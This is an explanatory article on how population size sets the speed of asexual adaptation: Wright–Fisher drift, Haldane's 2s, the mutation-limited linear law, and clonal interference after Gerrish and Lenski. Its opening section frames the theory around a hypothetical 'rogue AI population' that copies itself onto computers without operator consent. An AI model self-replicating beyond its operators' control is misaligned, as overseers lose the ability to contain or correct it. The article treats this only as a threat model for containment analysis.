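# Population size and the speed of adaptation: mutation-limited evolution, clonal interference, and rogue AI populations

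## Mutation, selection and chance in a population of copies

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how the inherited make-up of a population changes over generations. One of its older problems is how size affects the speed of adaptation in populations that reproduce by copying, as bacteria do when they divide. While such a population is small, a hundredfold increase in size makes it adapt roughly a hundred times faster, because it spends most of its time waiting for a useful change, and a hundred times as many individuals produce such changes a hundred times as often. Once the population is large, the same increase hardly speeds up adaptation, because useful changes then arise faster than they can spread, and the groups that carry them compete with one another.

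Biologists worked out the theory for microbes, but little in it depends on the copies being alive. It requires individuals that copy themselves and pass on their changes, and some limit on how many can exist at once. An AI system able to copy itself onto new computers might meet those conditions. The concern is a rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run and reproduce without the consent of any legitimate operator. If a tenfold increase in the number of computers such a population held sped up its adaptation tenfold, keeping it small would keep its evolution slow, and each machine taken back would help slow it. If the same increase barely sped up adaptation, reducing a very large population to a merely large one would do little to slow it. Whether the analogy holds at all depends on questions that microbiologists never had to settle, such as where heritable changes come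 from when a computer copies a file without error.

### The quantities

In asexual reproduction, each individual inherits everything from a single parent, apart from occasional changes called mutations. Real bacteria sometimes trade genes, but the basic theory leaves this out. An individual and all its descendants form a lineage, and a lineage can gain a useful mutation only if the mutation happens inside it.

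The population size, N, is the number of individuals competing and reproducing at one time. A flask with a million dividing bacteria and a million dormant ones has N = 1,000,000.

The beneficial mutation rate, U, is the chance per individual per generation of a heritable change that raises its growth rate. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) quotes experimental estimates for bacteria ranging from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. Multiplying U by the population size, N, gives the mutation supply, NU, which is the number of new beneficial mutations arising in the whole population per generation. With a million bacteria and U at one in a million, NU is 1. The best-known example is the experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Population Genetics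 and Evolution* (Krug, 2018) gives U as about 1.7 in a million and N as 33 million, so some 56 new beneficial mutations arise in each population every generation.

A generation is the average time between copying events along a lineage. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through 48 generations a day. Speeds of adaptation in the theory are per generation, so they must be converted to calendar time. If two populations adapt equally fast per generation, but one copies itself hourly and the other weekly, the first adapts 168 times faster in real time.

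In everyday biology, fitness means reproductive success. Desai and Fisher (2006), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, measure it as an exponential growth rate, r, so a lineage whose growth is unchecked multiplies by e^r each generation, or about 1 + r when r is small. Rates are convenient because they add. If one mutation raises r by 0.02 and another raises it by 0.03, together they raise it by 0.05, provided neither changes the other's effect, as the basic theory assumes.

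The selection coefficient, s, is the growth-rate advantage per generation that a mutation gives its carrier. With s = 0.02, carriers grow about 2% faster per generation than non-carriers, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every 35 generations. Park and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.05 as typical for beneficial mutations in bacterial experiments. The speed of adaptation, v, is how much the population's mean growth rate rises per generation. If one mutation with s = 0.02 takes over the population every thousand generations, v is 0.00002.

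### Selection

Selection, taken alone, is a simple and predictable process. Let x be the share of the population that carries a mutation with advantage s. Then x changes at the rate

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x),

which is slow when carriers are rare, fastest when they make up half the population, and slow again when few non-carriers remain. At s = 0.02 the climb from 1% to 99% takes about 460 generations.

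The same equation gives what Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under selection alone, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a measure of how widely individuals differ. When half the population carries a mutation with s = 0.02, the variance is s²/4, and mean fitness rises by 0.0001 per generation. When everyone carries it, the variance is zero and mean fitness stops rising. Selection uses up this variance, and in a population of copies only new mutations restore it. Desai and Fisher (the physicist Daniel Fisher, not Ronald) base their theory on this balance between selection and mutation.

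### The Wright–Fisher model

The standard model of the field, named after Ronald Fisher and the American geneticist Sewall Wright, represents reproduction as a random process. Each generation has N individuals and completely replaces the one before it. Each new individual has one parent, drawn at random from the previous generation with probability proportional to fitness, and the same parent can be drawn any number of times. The new individual inherits its parent's fitness and, with probability U, also receives a mutation that multiplies that fitness by 1 + s.

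Suppose one individual in a population of six has a mutation that gives it a 50% advantage, far more than a typical beneficial mutation gives. Each of the six places in the next generation goes to its offspring with probability 1.5/6.5, or 23%, so on average it leaves 1.4 offspring while the others leave 0.9 each. But there is still about a 21% chance that none of the six places goes to its offspring and the mutation is lost in the first generation.

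Only relative fitness matters here. If every individual's fitness doubled, the odds in the lottery would stay the same. A population can therefore adapt indefinitely without growing, becoming better able to outcompete its own ancestors.

The model has no geography, so any individual can take any place. Generations do not overlap, although the closely related Moran model replaces one individual at a time and counts N replacements as a generation. Park and colleagues judge that conclusions of biological interest mostly do not depend on such details, though some constants change by a factor of two. The usual version also assumes an unlimited supply of beneficial mutations. For a spreading population, the assumption that needs the most care is constant size, which is false while the population still has room to expand.

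### Drift, and why a head count can mislead

Population geneticists call the random part of these changes genetic drift. It is strongest for rare types. In a large Wright–Fisher population, an individual with no advantage has a 37% chance of leaving no offspring, and an individual with a 2% advantage has a 36% chance. In its first generations, a beneficial mutation is therefore almost as likely to be lost as one with no advantage. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that in this model a new mutation with a small advantage s escapes loss and eventually takes over with a probability of about 2s, if no other mutation interferes. At s = 0.02 that is 4%, so on average the mutation must arise 25 times before one of its lineages lasts.

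When types are equally fit, drift alone determines which one spreads. In a population of N individuals, each individual's lineage then has a 1/N chance of eventually making up the whole population, a process that takes on the order of N generations. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift when the selective advantage s is much larger than 1/N. In a population of a million, a 2% advantage is 20,000 times 1/N. In a population of twenty, where 1/N is 0.05, the same mutation fares little better than a neutral one. Drift can still eliminate beneficial mutations in large populations, but only while few individuals carry them.

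Real populations fluctuate in size and reproduce unevenly, so biologists use an effective population size, which is the size of an ideal Wright–Fisher population in which drift would be as strong as it is in the real one. It can be far below the head count. If a population repeatedly holds a million individuals for nine generations and crashes to a thousand in the tenth, its average head count is about 900,000. Its effective size is the harmonic mean (the number of generations divided by the sum of 1/N over those generations), which is about 9,900. The crashes cause most of the drift, since a mutant that exists in a single copy has one chance in a thousand of surviving one. Uneven reproduction also lowers the effective size. If only a thousand individuals in a million ever leave offspring, the other 999,000 add nothing to it.

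The figure of 33 million for Lenski's bacteria is an average over daily transfers to fresh medium. The average size that determines drift may differ from the one that determines the supply of new mutations, because mutations that arise in a large generation exist for a while even if the next crash destroys most of them.

### Fisher, Muller and the dispute over sex

The question of population size first arose when Ronald Fisher in 1930 and Muller (1932), in *Some Genetic Aspects of Sex*, independently asked what sexual reproduction is for. They reached nearly the same answer. Suppose useful mutations A and B arise in two unrelated individuals. In a sexual population, their descendants can mate and produce offspring that carry both mutations. In an asexual population, the two lineages can only compete. If A takes over, B is lost until it arises again in an individual that already has A. Muller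 drew this as a diagram of spreading and colliding bands and remarked that, on any reasonable premises, sexual organisms have an enormous advantage.

This argument applies only when the population is large enough for A and B to spread at the same time. In a small population, A has usually spread to everyone before B appears, so neither is wasted and the lack of exchange is no disadvantage.

Crow and Kimura (1965), in *Evolution in Sexual and Asexual Populations*, calculated the average number of generations between a beneficial mutation and the next one to occur among its descendants. With s = 0.01 and U at one in a hundred million, their formula gives a wait of about 100,000 generations in a population of a thousand. In a population of 100,000 the wait is about 2,150 generations, so a hundredfold increase in size makes evolution 47 times faster. The next hundredfold increase, to ten million,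 shortens the wait only to about 1,390 generations, and the one after that, to a billion, shortens it by less than 1%. In this calculation, the speed of evolution has a ceiling in an asexual population but keeps rising in proportion to N in a sexual one. Crow and Kimura left out the random loss of new mutations because it affects both kinds of population alike. That is fair for comparing the two, but it makes the calculated waits much too short.

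John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, disputed the argument in 1968 with a counterexample. According to Crow and Kimura's reply, one of the conclusions he questioned was that exchange helps most when the population is large. In his model, which had two possible mutations and an effectively infinite population, sex made no difference to the speed of evolution. An infinite population contains every combination from the start, so some individuals already carry both A and B, at a tiny frequency, and selection raises that frequency at the same pace with or without exchange. Eshel and Feldman (1970), in *On the Evolutionary Effect of Recombination*, proved that the two paces are exactly equal when the two advantages multiply. They also found that when A and B together give a larger advantage than that, exchange slows the spread of the double mutant, because mating with ordinary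 individuals breaks up the pair.

Both sides had calculated correctly but assumed different population sizes. Felsenstein (1974), in *The Evolutionary Advantage of Recombination*, reviewed the models and found that exchange gave an advantage in finite populations and none in infinite ones. In a finite population, two mutations that arise at about the same time almost always arise in different individuals. Felsenstein (1988), in *Sex and the Evolution of Recombination*, identified this accident of sampling, a form of drift, as what exchange repairs. The finite models are much more realistic. If mutations A and B each occur in one birth per million, both occur together in one birth per trillion, which in a population of a million means once in a million generations. Park and colleagues calculated that, for s = 0.02 and U = 1 in 100,000, a population would need about 10^1439 individuals before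 the infinite model described it.

Maynard Smith's objection therefore does not exempt large asexual populations from the Fisher–Muller effect. But the ceiling on the speed of adaptation does not hold in the form Crow and Kimura gave it. Krug (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Biological Evolution*, reports that in later calculations, which assume mutations of equal benefit, a large population's speed of adaptation rises with the logarithm of its size, N, without a limit at any realistic size. Growth from a million to a hundred million raises that logarithm by a third.

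## Adaptation when beneficial mutations are rare

When beneficial mutations are rare, a population of copies adapts in separate steps. A mutation arises, its lineage survives the early generations, when it could easily die out by chance, and the mutation then spreads until almost every copy carries it. In this mutation-limited regime, each sweep ends before the next beneficial mutation establishes. Desai and Fisher call it the successional-mutations regime, and Krug calls it periodic selection.

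Each step raises the population's growth rate by s, so the speed of adaptation is s divided by the average time between steps. That time depends mainly on how often beneficial mutations arise and how many of them survive.

### The chance that a new mutant's lineage survives

In Desai and Fisher's model, every individual dies at rate 1 per generation. Carriers of a new beneficial mutation reproduce at rate 1 + s, and individuals without it at rate 1. While carriers are rare, they hardly compete with one another, so each one's fate is independent of the others'.

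Let p be the probability that a lineage founded by one mutant eventually dies out. The first event in the mutant's life is either its death, with probability 1/(2 + s), or a birth, with probability (1 + s)/(2 + s). After a birth there are two mutants, and both of their lineages must fail, which has probability p². So

p = 1/(2 + s) + p²·(1 + s)/(2 + s).

The solution below 1 is p = 1/(1 + s), so the lineage survives with probability s/(1 + s), which is about s when s is small. At s = 0.02, 98% of new beneficial mutants leave no lasting lineage. The survival probability is proportional to s because s is the excess of births over deaths, and without that excess a lineage that stays rare always dies out.

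In the Wright–Fisher model the same chance is about 2s, as Haldane found. The constant differs because the models differ in how unevenly individuals reproduce. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* that, for a broad family of models, the chance approaches 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. In the Wright–Fisher model that variance is about 1, which gives 2s. In Desai and Fisher's model, some individuals live long and reproduce many times, while half die without reproducing. This makes the variance 2, which gives s.

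Estimates for dividing bacteria are higher. If a cell splits and each daughter has an independent one-in-two chance of remaining in a population of constant size, the variance is 1/2 and the formula gives 4s. Gerrish and Lenski obtained that value, and a different calculation in *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* agrees with it. Johnson and Gerrish (2002) re-examined the result in *The Fixation Probability of a Beneficial Allele*, and Desai and Fisher cite their work for a figure closer to 2.8s.

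All these constants apply to small advantages. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations in which a single mutant started in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The share of runs in which the mutant took over was close to 2s for small s but fell below 2s as s grew, as it had to, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

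The population size does not appear in any of these results. A fuller approximation for the Wright–Fisher model, which Park and colleagues quote, does include it:

probability of taking over ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For s = 0.02, a single mutant's probability of fixation is 7% at N = 20, where drift dominates, and 3.9% at both N = 200 and N = 1,000,000. Once Ns is well above 1, a larger population produces more mutants but does not improve each one's chance of fixing.

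### Why a lineage is safe at about 1/s carriers

A lineage with n carriers dies out only if every carrier's descendants die out. In Desai and Fisher's model, this has probability (1/(1 + s))^n, or about e^(−sn). At s = 0.02, a lineage with 50 carriers still has a 37% chance of dying out. With 150 carriers the chance is 5%, and with 250 it is below 1%. The risk therefore falls substantially once a lineage reaches about 1/s carriers, here 50, but the lineage is secure only at a few times that number.

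The 1/s scale comes from comparing the effects of drift and selection. Drift takes roughly n generations to eliminate a lineage of n carriers. In that time, selection adds about sn carriers per generation, or sn² in all. This gain exceeds the n carriers that drift could remove when n is greater than 1/s.

Lineages that survive also grow unusually fast at the start, because those that grew slowly mostly died. After 50 generations, a lineage with s = 0.02 has 2.7 members on average if extinct lineages are counted, and almost 90 if they are not. Desai and Fisher show that an average surviving lineage later has about the size it would have had if it had started with 1/s individuals and grown steadily at rate s. According to Park and colleagues, the equivalent starting number in the Wright–Fisher model is 1/(2s).

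### The linear law

The population produces NU new beneficial mutants per generation, and a fraction s of them establish. A successful mutant therefore appears once every 1/(NUs) generations on average, and each one raises the growth rate by s. The speed of adaptation is

v = s × NUs = NUs².

For a Wright–Fisher population the right-hand side becomes 2NUs², and for dividing bacteria it becomes 2.8NUs², using the estimate above. In each case the speed is proportional to N, so a population ten times as large adapts ten times as fast. Doubling s quadruples the speed, because stronger mutations survive more often and each one that survives adds more to fitness.

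The speed of adaptation depends on N and U only through their product. A population of a million with U = 10⁻⁸ adapts as fast as a population of ten thousand with U = 10⁻⁶. This holds only in the mutation-limited regime.

The law gives an average, and individual populations vary widely around it. Successful mutants appear at random times, so if the average wait is 5,000 generations, about one wait in seven lasts longer than 10,000. Chance also affects which mutation comes next, because the first to establish takes over whether or not it is the best available. If all the available mutations arise equally often, Krug gives each one's probability of being next as its selection coefficient divided by the sum of all their selection coefficients. With three available mutations whose coefficients are 1%, 2% and 3%, the best comes next half the time.

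Two populations that start out identical can therefore evolve differently. If ten equally beneficial mutations are available, the chance that both populations acquire the same one first is 10%. Krug reports a result by the biologist H. Allen Orr that this chance rises to 18% when the mutations' advantages follow one of several common statistical distributions, because both populations then tend to acquire the more beneficial mutations first.

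### How long a sweep takes

The linear law ignores the time that a successful mutation needs to spread. A lineage that has just established makes up a share of about 1/(Ns) of the population. From there selection makes that share grow almost exponentially for as long as it is small. The carriers reach half the population after about

ln(Ns)/s generations.

For N = 10,000 and s = 0.02, this is 265 generations. In a population a hundred times larger it is 495, because exponential growth by another factor of a hundred takes only 230 more generations.

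Desai and Fisher consider the sweep over once carriers make up a large fraction of the population, because most new mutants then arise among carriers and the next step can begin. Replacing the remaining non-carriers takes about as long as the sweep up to that point. Park and colleagues, and Krug, measure from a single carrier until only one non-carrier remains, which takes 2·ln(N)/s generations, or 921 in the smaller population.

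Some papers give the shorter version as ln(N)/s, without the s inside the logarithm. This assumes that the surviving lineage grew at rate s from a single individual, so it leaves out the fast early growth of survivors. Desai and Fisher put the resulting error at about 500 generations when s is near 0.01.

### Where the regime ends

As the population grows, the wait for the next successful mutation shrinks in proportion to N, while the sweep slowly lengthens. The ratio of the sweep time to the wait is

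[ln(Ns)/s] ÷ [1/(NUs)] = NU·ln(Ns).

The ratio of a sweep's duration to the wait between establishing mutations depends on s only through a logarithm, because stronger mutations spread faster but also establish more often. This ratio is about NU ln(Ns), where NU is the mutation supply. When it is far below 1, each sweep ends long before the next mutation establishes. As it nears 1, which happens when NU is about 1/ln(Ns), sweeps begin to overlap and the linear law fails.

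Park and colleagues state that sweeps occur separately when NU·ln(N) is far below 1. They put the wait for a successful mutation at 1/(2NUs) and the duration of its sweep at 2·ln(N)/s. The exact ratio of sweep time to waiting time is therefore 4NU·ln(N), but the 4 can be dropped when the condition is only that the ratio be far below 1. Krug assumes that mutants survive with probability s and keeps the constant, writing 2NU·ln(N). Gerrish and Lenski gave a simpler rule, that competition between lineages matters once NU exceeds about 0.1.

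The rules define the start and finish of a sweep differently and use different survival constants, but these choices shift the threshold by only a small factor. The logarithm varies so slowly that a constant can nearly replace it. When Ns rises from a hundred to a million, 1/ln(Ns) falls only from 0.22 to 0.07, a range that includes Gerrish and Lenski's 0.1. For s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, the threshold population size is about 127,000 by Desai and Fisher's rule, 100,000 by Gerrish and Lenski's, about 88,000 by Park and colleagues', and about 47,000 by Krug's. Even a tenfold uncertainty in U affects the threshold more than the choice of rule does, and estimates of U for bacteria are usually less certain than that.

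Lenski's bacteria are far beyond the threshold by any of these criteria. Krug's expression is about 2,000 for those populations of 33 million. At the same beneficial mutation rate, NU would stay under 0.1 only in populations below about 60,000.

### Crossing from one regime to the other

The change is gradual, and Desai and Fisher derive a formula for it. They count the next mutation only if it arises in a descendant of the last successful one, since otherwise the two cannot end up together. At a time t after the last mutation established, the number of its carriers is

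N·e^(st) / (Ns + e^(st)),

which starts near 1/s and levels off at N. On average, one new mutant in every 1/s survives, so the next step comes when the carriers have together produced about 1/s new mutants. Adding up the carriers over time and solving for that moment gives, when NU is well below 1,

time between steps ≈ ln(Ns)/s + 1/(NUs).

This is the sweep time plus the wait. The carriers must first become numerous, and only then does the population produce useful mutants at the full rate. Since each step is worth s, the speed is

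v ≈ s² / (ln(Ns) + 1/(NU)).

When 1/(NU) is much larger than ln(Ns), the logarithm is negligible and the formula reduces to the linear law, v = NUs². Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the full formula by NU gives v = NUs² / (1 + NU·ln(Ns)), which is the linear law divided by one plus the threshold ratio. Overlap between sweep and wait reduces the speed by 9% when that ratio is 0.1, and by half when it is 1.

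Felsenstein had already derived nearly the same expression, with the constants of the Wright–Fisher model, by correcting Crow and Kimura's calculation to count only mutations that establish. Park and colleagues present it in that form. The correction changes Crow and Kimura's numbers a great deal. With the same s and U as in their example, the waits become about 5 million generations in a population of a thousand and 51,000 in a population of 100,000. The hundredfold increase in size therefore makes evolution 99 times faster instead of 47, because successful mutants are so much rarer that the population must be larger before their sweeps overlap.

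Park and colleagues also explain why the repaired formula is a lower bound. In the formula, the second mutation has an advantage of s over its competitors. But if the second mutation arises before the first has finished spreading, some competitors carry neither mutation, and the double mutant has an advantage of 2s over them. The error is negligible when sweeps are well separated, but it matters more in larger populations, which adapt faster than the maximum speed implied by the formula.

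### A worked example

With Desai and Fisher's constant, a new mutant survives with probability s. If s = 0.02, U = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000, one beneficial mutant arises every 100 generations on average and one in fifty establishes, so one establishes about every 5,000 generations. The linear law gives v = 0.01 × 0.0004 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. In the crossover formula, 1/(NU) is 100 and ln(200) is 5.3, so v = 0.0004/105.3 = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The linear law is therefore about 5% too high.

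At N = 100,000, the linear law gives 4 × 10⁻⁵. Since 1/(NU) is 10 and ln(2,000) is 7.6, v = 0.0004/17.6 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, a little over half the linear prediction.

| Population size | Wait, in generations | Sweep, in generations | NU·ln(Ns) | Linear law | Crossover formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 150 | 0.003 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 265 | 0.05 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
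| 100,000 | 500 | 380 | 0.76 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first tenfold increase in population size in the table makes adaptation 9.5 times faster, but the second makes it only 6 times faster. The population of 1,000 needs about 250,000 generations to gain the five mutations that raise its growth rate by 0.1, the population of 10,000 needs about 26,000, and the population of 100,000 needs about 4,400. For bacteria that divide every half hour, those times are roughly 14 years, 18 months and 3 months.

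### What simulations show

Park and colleagues simulated Wright–Fisher populations of 10⁴, 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ individuals, all with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁶. They drew each mutation's advantage from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02, so weak mutations were common and strong ones rare. In each run they tracked the shares of the five most common genotypes (groups of individuals with the same set of mutations).

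When mutations differ in advantage, the numbers that go into the linear law change. Mutations with larger advantages are more likely to survive, so the average advantage among mutations that establish is 0.04, twice the average among those that arise. At N = 10⁴, with the Wright–Fisher survival chance of 2s, a mutation establishes about every 2,500 generations, and one with an advantage of 0.04 takes about 460 generations to spread from a single carrier to the whole population. In the simulation of that size, sweeps came one at a time, and mean fitness rose in clear steps.

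At N = 10⁵ the wait falls to 250 generations, while the sweep takes about 580. In this simulation the third most common genotype became visible, so a new lineage was already growing while two others were still competing. Park and colleagues take this as the onset of competition between lineages. Their product, NU·ln(N), is 1.15 at this size, so comparing the two times predicts the change at about the population size where it appeared.

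In the larger populations, the wait falls to 25 generations at N = 10⁶ and 2.5 at N = 10⁷, while a sweep without interference would take 700 to 800 generations. Many mutations were therefore spreading at once, and mean fitness rose more smoothly. Distinct steps still occurred when an exceptionally beneficial mutation arose and spread faster than the rest.

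## Competition between beneficial mutations

When sweeps overlap, lineages carrying different beneficial mutations compete, which biologists call clonal interference. Some biologists use the term only when the competing mutations differ in strength. The older calculations assumed that all the mutations were equally strong.

### The ceiling in the Crow–Kimura–Felsenstein formula

The crossover formula for overlapping sweeps holds while the mutation supply, NU, is well below 1. Felsenstein's correction of Crow and Kimura, which Park and colleagues give in full, has no such restriction:

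v = s² / ln[2Ns·(e^(1/(2NU)) − 1)].

In small populations this reduces to the linear law. In large ones, e^(1/(2NU)) − 1 is almost exactly 1/(2NU), so the population size cancels and the speed settles at

v = s² / ln(s/U).

With s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, the maximum speed of adaptation is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one step about every 495 generations. By the formula, a population of 100,000 adapts at 75% of that speed and a population of a million at 97%, so larger populations adapt barely faster.

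The ceiling arises because the formula measures the time from one established mutation to the next one that establishes among its descendants. With these numbers, a newly established lineage grows as if it had started with 25 carriers, and after 495 generations it has 500,000. By then its members have produced about 25 further beneficial mutants, each with a one in 25 chance of surviving drift. This takes as long in a population of a billion as in a population of ten million, because in both the lineage is still too rare for its growth to slow.

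The formula gives only a lower bound on the speed, so adaptation can exceed its ceiling, and the formula falls furthest short in very large populations. In a population of a billion, those 500,000 carriers make up 0.05%. Almost all the competitors therefore lack both mutations, and the double mutant's advantage is close to 2s rather than the formula's s. Its lineage grows twice as fast and produces a triple mutant in about half the time. In Park and colleagues' simulations with these values of s and U, the formula matched the slowdown near the onset of interference but failed in larger populations, where adaptation kept speeding up.

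### Gerrish and Lenski's theory

When all beneficial mutations are equally strong, selection can favor one lineage over another only if the favored lineage carries more of them. Real mutations differ in strength, so a lineage can also lose to one carrying a single stronger mutation that arose later. The evolutionary biologists Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski based their 1998 theory of clonal interference on this possibility.

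They assumed that the strengths of new beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the chance that a new mutation is stronger than s is e^(−αs). With α = 50, the mean is 2%, about 37% of mutations exceed 2%, and fewer than 1% exceed 10%. The reasoning is that an organism is already well adapted, so the few changes that improve it come from the extreme upper tail of all possible changes, and such tails tend to take a few standard forms, including the exponential. The evidence is mixed. In *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MacLean and Buckling (2009) measured the effects of mutations that let a bacterium resist an antibiotic. The distribution was exponential when the starting strain was moderately or highly fit, but when the strain was badly impaired there were more large effects than an exponential predicts.

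A beneficial mutation of strength s that has survived drift will take over unless a stronger rival establishes first. The expected number of such rivals, λ(s), depends on how many beneficial mutations arise during the sweep. A sweep from one carrier to the whole population takes 2·ln(N)/s generations. On average, half the population lacks the mutation during that time, so the number of non-carriers, summed over all generations of the sweep, is N·ln(N)/s. Multiplying this by the beneficial mutation rate U gives the number of beneficial mutations that arise among them.

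Most of these are no threat. Only a fraction e^(−αs) are stronger than s, and only some of those survive drift. In an exponential distribution, the mutations stronger than s exceed it by 1/α on average, whatever s is. Since the survival chance π is proportional to strength when s is small, the average survival chance of the stronger mutations is π(s + 1/α). Therefore

λ(s) = (U/s)·N·ln(N)·e^(−αs)·π(s + 1/α).

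Rivals arise at random, so the chance that none establishes during the sweep is e^(−λ(s)). A new mutation of strength s takes over with probability

π(s)·e^(−λ(s)).

With U = 10⁻⁶, α = 50 and the Wright–Fisher survival chance of 2s, a mutation with a 10% advantage that has survived drift takes over with probability 99.9% in a population of ten thousand, 80% in a million and 7% in ten million. In a population of a hundred million, it has practically no chance, because about 30 stronger beneficial mutations establish during its sweep. A surviving mutation with the average advantage, 2%, takes over 87% of the time in a population of ten thousand and almost never in a population of a million.

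### Why the winners get stronger

The speed of adaptation is the substitution rate (the number of mutations that take over per generation) times the mean effect (the average strength of those mutations). The substitution rate is the sum, over all strengths, of the chance that a mutation of that strength takes over times the rate at which such mutations arise. Gerrish and Lenski's formulas give the following values for U = 10⁻⁶, a mean strength of 2% and a survival chance of 2s.

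| Population size | One winner every | Mean advantage of winners | Speed of adaptation | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 2,800 generations | 4.3% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁵ | 510 generations | 5.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 220 generations | 9.2% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁷ | 150 generations | 13.6% | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁸ | 120 generations | 18.2% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹ |

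A 10,000-fold increase in population size, from the first row to the last, makes adaptation about a hundred times faster. Successive tenfold increases speed it up by factors of 7.4, 3.8, 2.2 and 1.7. In the larger populations, most of the remaining gain comes from the winning mutations having larger benefits, because the time between them barely shortens.

Winning mutations are stronger in a larger population because more mutations arise during each sweep, and roughly the best of them wins. In the smallest population, the average winner is only about twice as strong as the average new mutation, and drift accounts for most of that difference. In the largest population, a winner has to be the best of several hundred established mutations.

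The best of M draws from an exponential distribution has a strength of about ln(M)/α, so the strength of the winners grows with the logarithm of the population size. Sweeps in a larger population have more individuals to replace, but the winners are stronger, and the two effects nearly cancel. The interval between winners therefore approaches a constant as the population grows. Wilke, in *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (2004), showed that the substitution rate in this theory approaches the mean strength of new mutations. At a mean of 2%, that is one winner every 50 generations, but the rate rises so slowly that it is still less than half this limit in a population of a hundred million.

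With a nearly constant rate of winners, each of a strength proportional to ln(N), the speed grows roughly as

v ≈ ln(N)/α².

Wilke showed that the speed of adaptation does not approach a finite limit as the population grows. The number of beneficial mutations that spread to the whole population per generation does approach a limit, but their average benefit keeps rising. Gerrish and Lenski had concluded that the speed itself approaches a limit, which Park and colleagues describe as an error.

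For astronomically large populations, the predicted speed of adaptation depends on how the model treats very strong mutations. If a mutation multiplies fitness by 1 + s, very strong mutations add less than s to the logarithm of fitness, and Wilke found that the speed then grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of population size. Park and colleagues also corrected the sweep time for such mutations and found that the predicted speed eventually declines towards zero. With typical parameter values, this decline appears only far beyond 10¹⁰⁰ individuals, and the correction makes little difference below 10²⁰.

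The logarithmic growth depends on a supply of ever stronger mutations. Wilke expected the speed to reach an upper limit without mutations of large effect. This holds only if each successful lineage owes its advantage to a single mutation, since lineages can also take over by accumulating several mutations of ordinary effect.

### The leapfrog effect

Competition between unequal mutations can also make a population appear to reverse an earlier change. For example, suppose a mutation A, which raises fitness by 5%, has established in a population of ten million. Two hundred generations later, a mutation B, which raises fitness by 8%, establishes in an individual without A. A then has about 220,000 carriers, or 2% of the population, so 98% of new mutants still arise among individuals that lack it.

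A keeps spreading because B's carriers are too rare to slow it, and by generation 400 it has reached about 99% of the population. But B's lineage grows 3% faster per generation than A's, so the two are equally common around generation 550, and by generation 700 about 99% of the population carries B and lacks A.

Gerrish and Lenski called this the leapfrog effect. The most common type at generation 700 descends directly from the original ancestor, not from the most common type at generation 400, and is more closely related to the ancestor than to the type it replaced. Anyone who sampled the population only at these times would see a mutation take over and then vanish, even though it had not become harmful.

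Interference also reduced the population's total gain. B gave its carriers an 8% advantage over the ancestor, but the population's growth rate rose by only 3% when B replaced A. If B had arisen in an individual that already carried A, the population would have kept both gains and ended up 13% ahead of the ancestor.

### Estimating the mutation rate from the winners

Gerrish and Lenski used their formulas to estimate U and α, which nobody could measure directly, from how often fitness jumped in Lenski's bacteria and how large the jumps were. In one population, with N at 33 million, they counted three jumps in about 1,400 generations. This gave U = 2 × 10⁻⁹ and α = 35. This value of α means that the average new beneficial mutation raised fitness by 2.9%.

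With these values and their survival chance of 4s, the formulas give one successful mutation about every 370 generations, with a mean advantage of about 9%. Without interference, a mutation would take over about every 130 generations, with a mean advantage of 5.7%. Interference would therefore have eliminated almost two thirds of the mutations that survived drift and slowed adaptation to a little under 60% of the speed it would otherwise have had.

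Later estimates of U are much higher. According to Wilke, Daniel Rozen and colleagues measured the advantages of winning mutations in *E. coli* in 2002 and fitted the theory to the whole distribution of those advantages. They obtained a mean strength of 2.4% and U = 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times Gerrish and Lenski's figure. Krug's value for Lenski's populations, 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, is more than 800 times Gerrish and Lenski's.

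Clonal interference hides most beneficial mutations from anyone who observes only the winners, the mutations that spread through the whole population. In a large population, the frequency and strength of the winners depend on the beneficial mutation rate, U, mainly through its logarithm, so very different mutation rates produce similar fitness records. Suppose the average beneficial mutation in Lenski's population gave an advantage of 1% instead of 2.9%, and U was 2 × 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the original estimate. Gerrish and Lenski's formulas then still give winners with a mean advantage of about 9%, arriving about every 210 generations instead of every 370. Three jumps in fitness are too few to tell these cases apart with any confidence.

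Gerrish and Lenski's method treats each jump as a single mutation, so if a winning lineage gained several weaker mutations on the way, the method overestimates how strong mutations are and underestimates how common they are. Park and colleagues also warn that estimates of U and the typical strength depend heavily on the assumed distribution of strengths.

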